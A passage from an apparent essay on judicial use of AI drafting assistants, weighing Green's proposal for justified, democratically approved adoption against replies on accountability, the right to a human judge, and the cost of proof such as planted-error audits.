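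Green proposes that an agency be allowed to use an algorithm with human oversight only after justifying it in writing and receiving democratic approval. The agency would have to explain why the tool suits the decision and give evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification before the approval decision. The agency could not use a tool that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer.

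This would require a court to show, before buying a drafting assistant, that judges using it make fewer errors than judges working without it. Courts usually buy the assistant first and then tell judges to check it. No court tool described so far has met that standard with evidence from a range of working judges. The bail trial in Dane County came closest in method, but it covered one judge and found no significant improvement.

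### Replies to Green

#### Someone has to answer for the decision

One reply is that review has value even if judges catch few errors, because part of its purpose is to make a named person responsible. Under Quebec's guidelines, a judge answers for every fact and citation and can't blame the tool. If the losing party appeals, a higher court can examine that judge's reasons.

It is a weak guarantee of careful review, though. Lee discusses *Cojocaru*, in which a judge had copied large parts of one side's submissions. Canada's Supreme Court held that copying doesn't automatically invalidate a judgment. Courts presume that judges did their job unless a reasonable person would conclude that the judge hadn't independently considered the issues. An appeal on that basis can expose a judge who didn't think about the case, but not one who did and still missed a wrong date.

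Holding the judge responsible for the order also doesn't have to prevent holding others responsible for the tool. The judge can answer for a wrongful judgment, the court's managers for allowing only four minutes per file, and the vendor for a tool that confuses fees with payments. Green's objection applies to rules that hold only the judge responsible.

#### The right to a human judge

A defendant may have a right to a decision from a person who can listen, understand an unusual circumstance and show mercy, even if a study found that software made fewer mistakes. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in courts include the principles that people must have effective access to a human judge and that AI outputs are never binding.

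This is a good argument against removing judges, but Green doesn't propose that. The right to a human judge also means that a court can't let the software decide, even if tests show that review by judges adds more errors than it removes. The court has to improve the review, restrict the tool to easier tasks or stop using it. That right therefore makes evidence about review more important.

#### The cost of proof

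Proving that a tool works before adopting it can be expensive. A randomised trial may need thousands of cases and years of follow-up, by which time the developers will have replaced the model, and small courts could never afford one. Delay also harms people. If the Los Angeles court really grants over a thousand erroneous default judgments a year, a tool that prevented half of them would spare hundreds of debtors for each year it arrived earlier.

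Some kinds of proof take less work. With 96 planted errors, a court could estimate its reviewers' overall catch rate to within about ten percentage points. If it put one error in every tenth file, reviewers would have to read 960 files, which would take 64 hours at four minutes each. Preparing the errors would take additional time, but most courts would learn far more than they know now. A fair compromise would be to start with a limited pilot on closed cases and allow wider use only if the results are good enough.

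Democratic approval raises a separate difficulty, because politicians who approve judges' tools could use that power to influence judgments. One model is Brazil's national committee, where councillors and judges hold most of the votes, and representatives of lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society can speak but not vote. Green would probably want the public to have more power.

Frequent updates are the harder problem, since a result for one version may not hold for the next. A court could limit the extra work by adapting the AI Act's treatment of planned changes and seeking approval once for a fixed procedure. The procedure would set out which corrections may enter training, which held-out test a new version must pass and how often reviewers must be tested with planted errors. The court would need fresh approval only to depart from that procedure or use the tool for something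 new.
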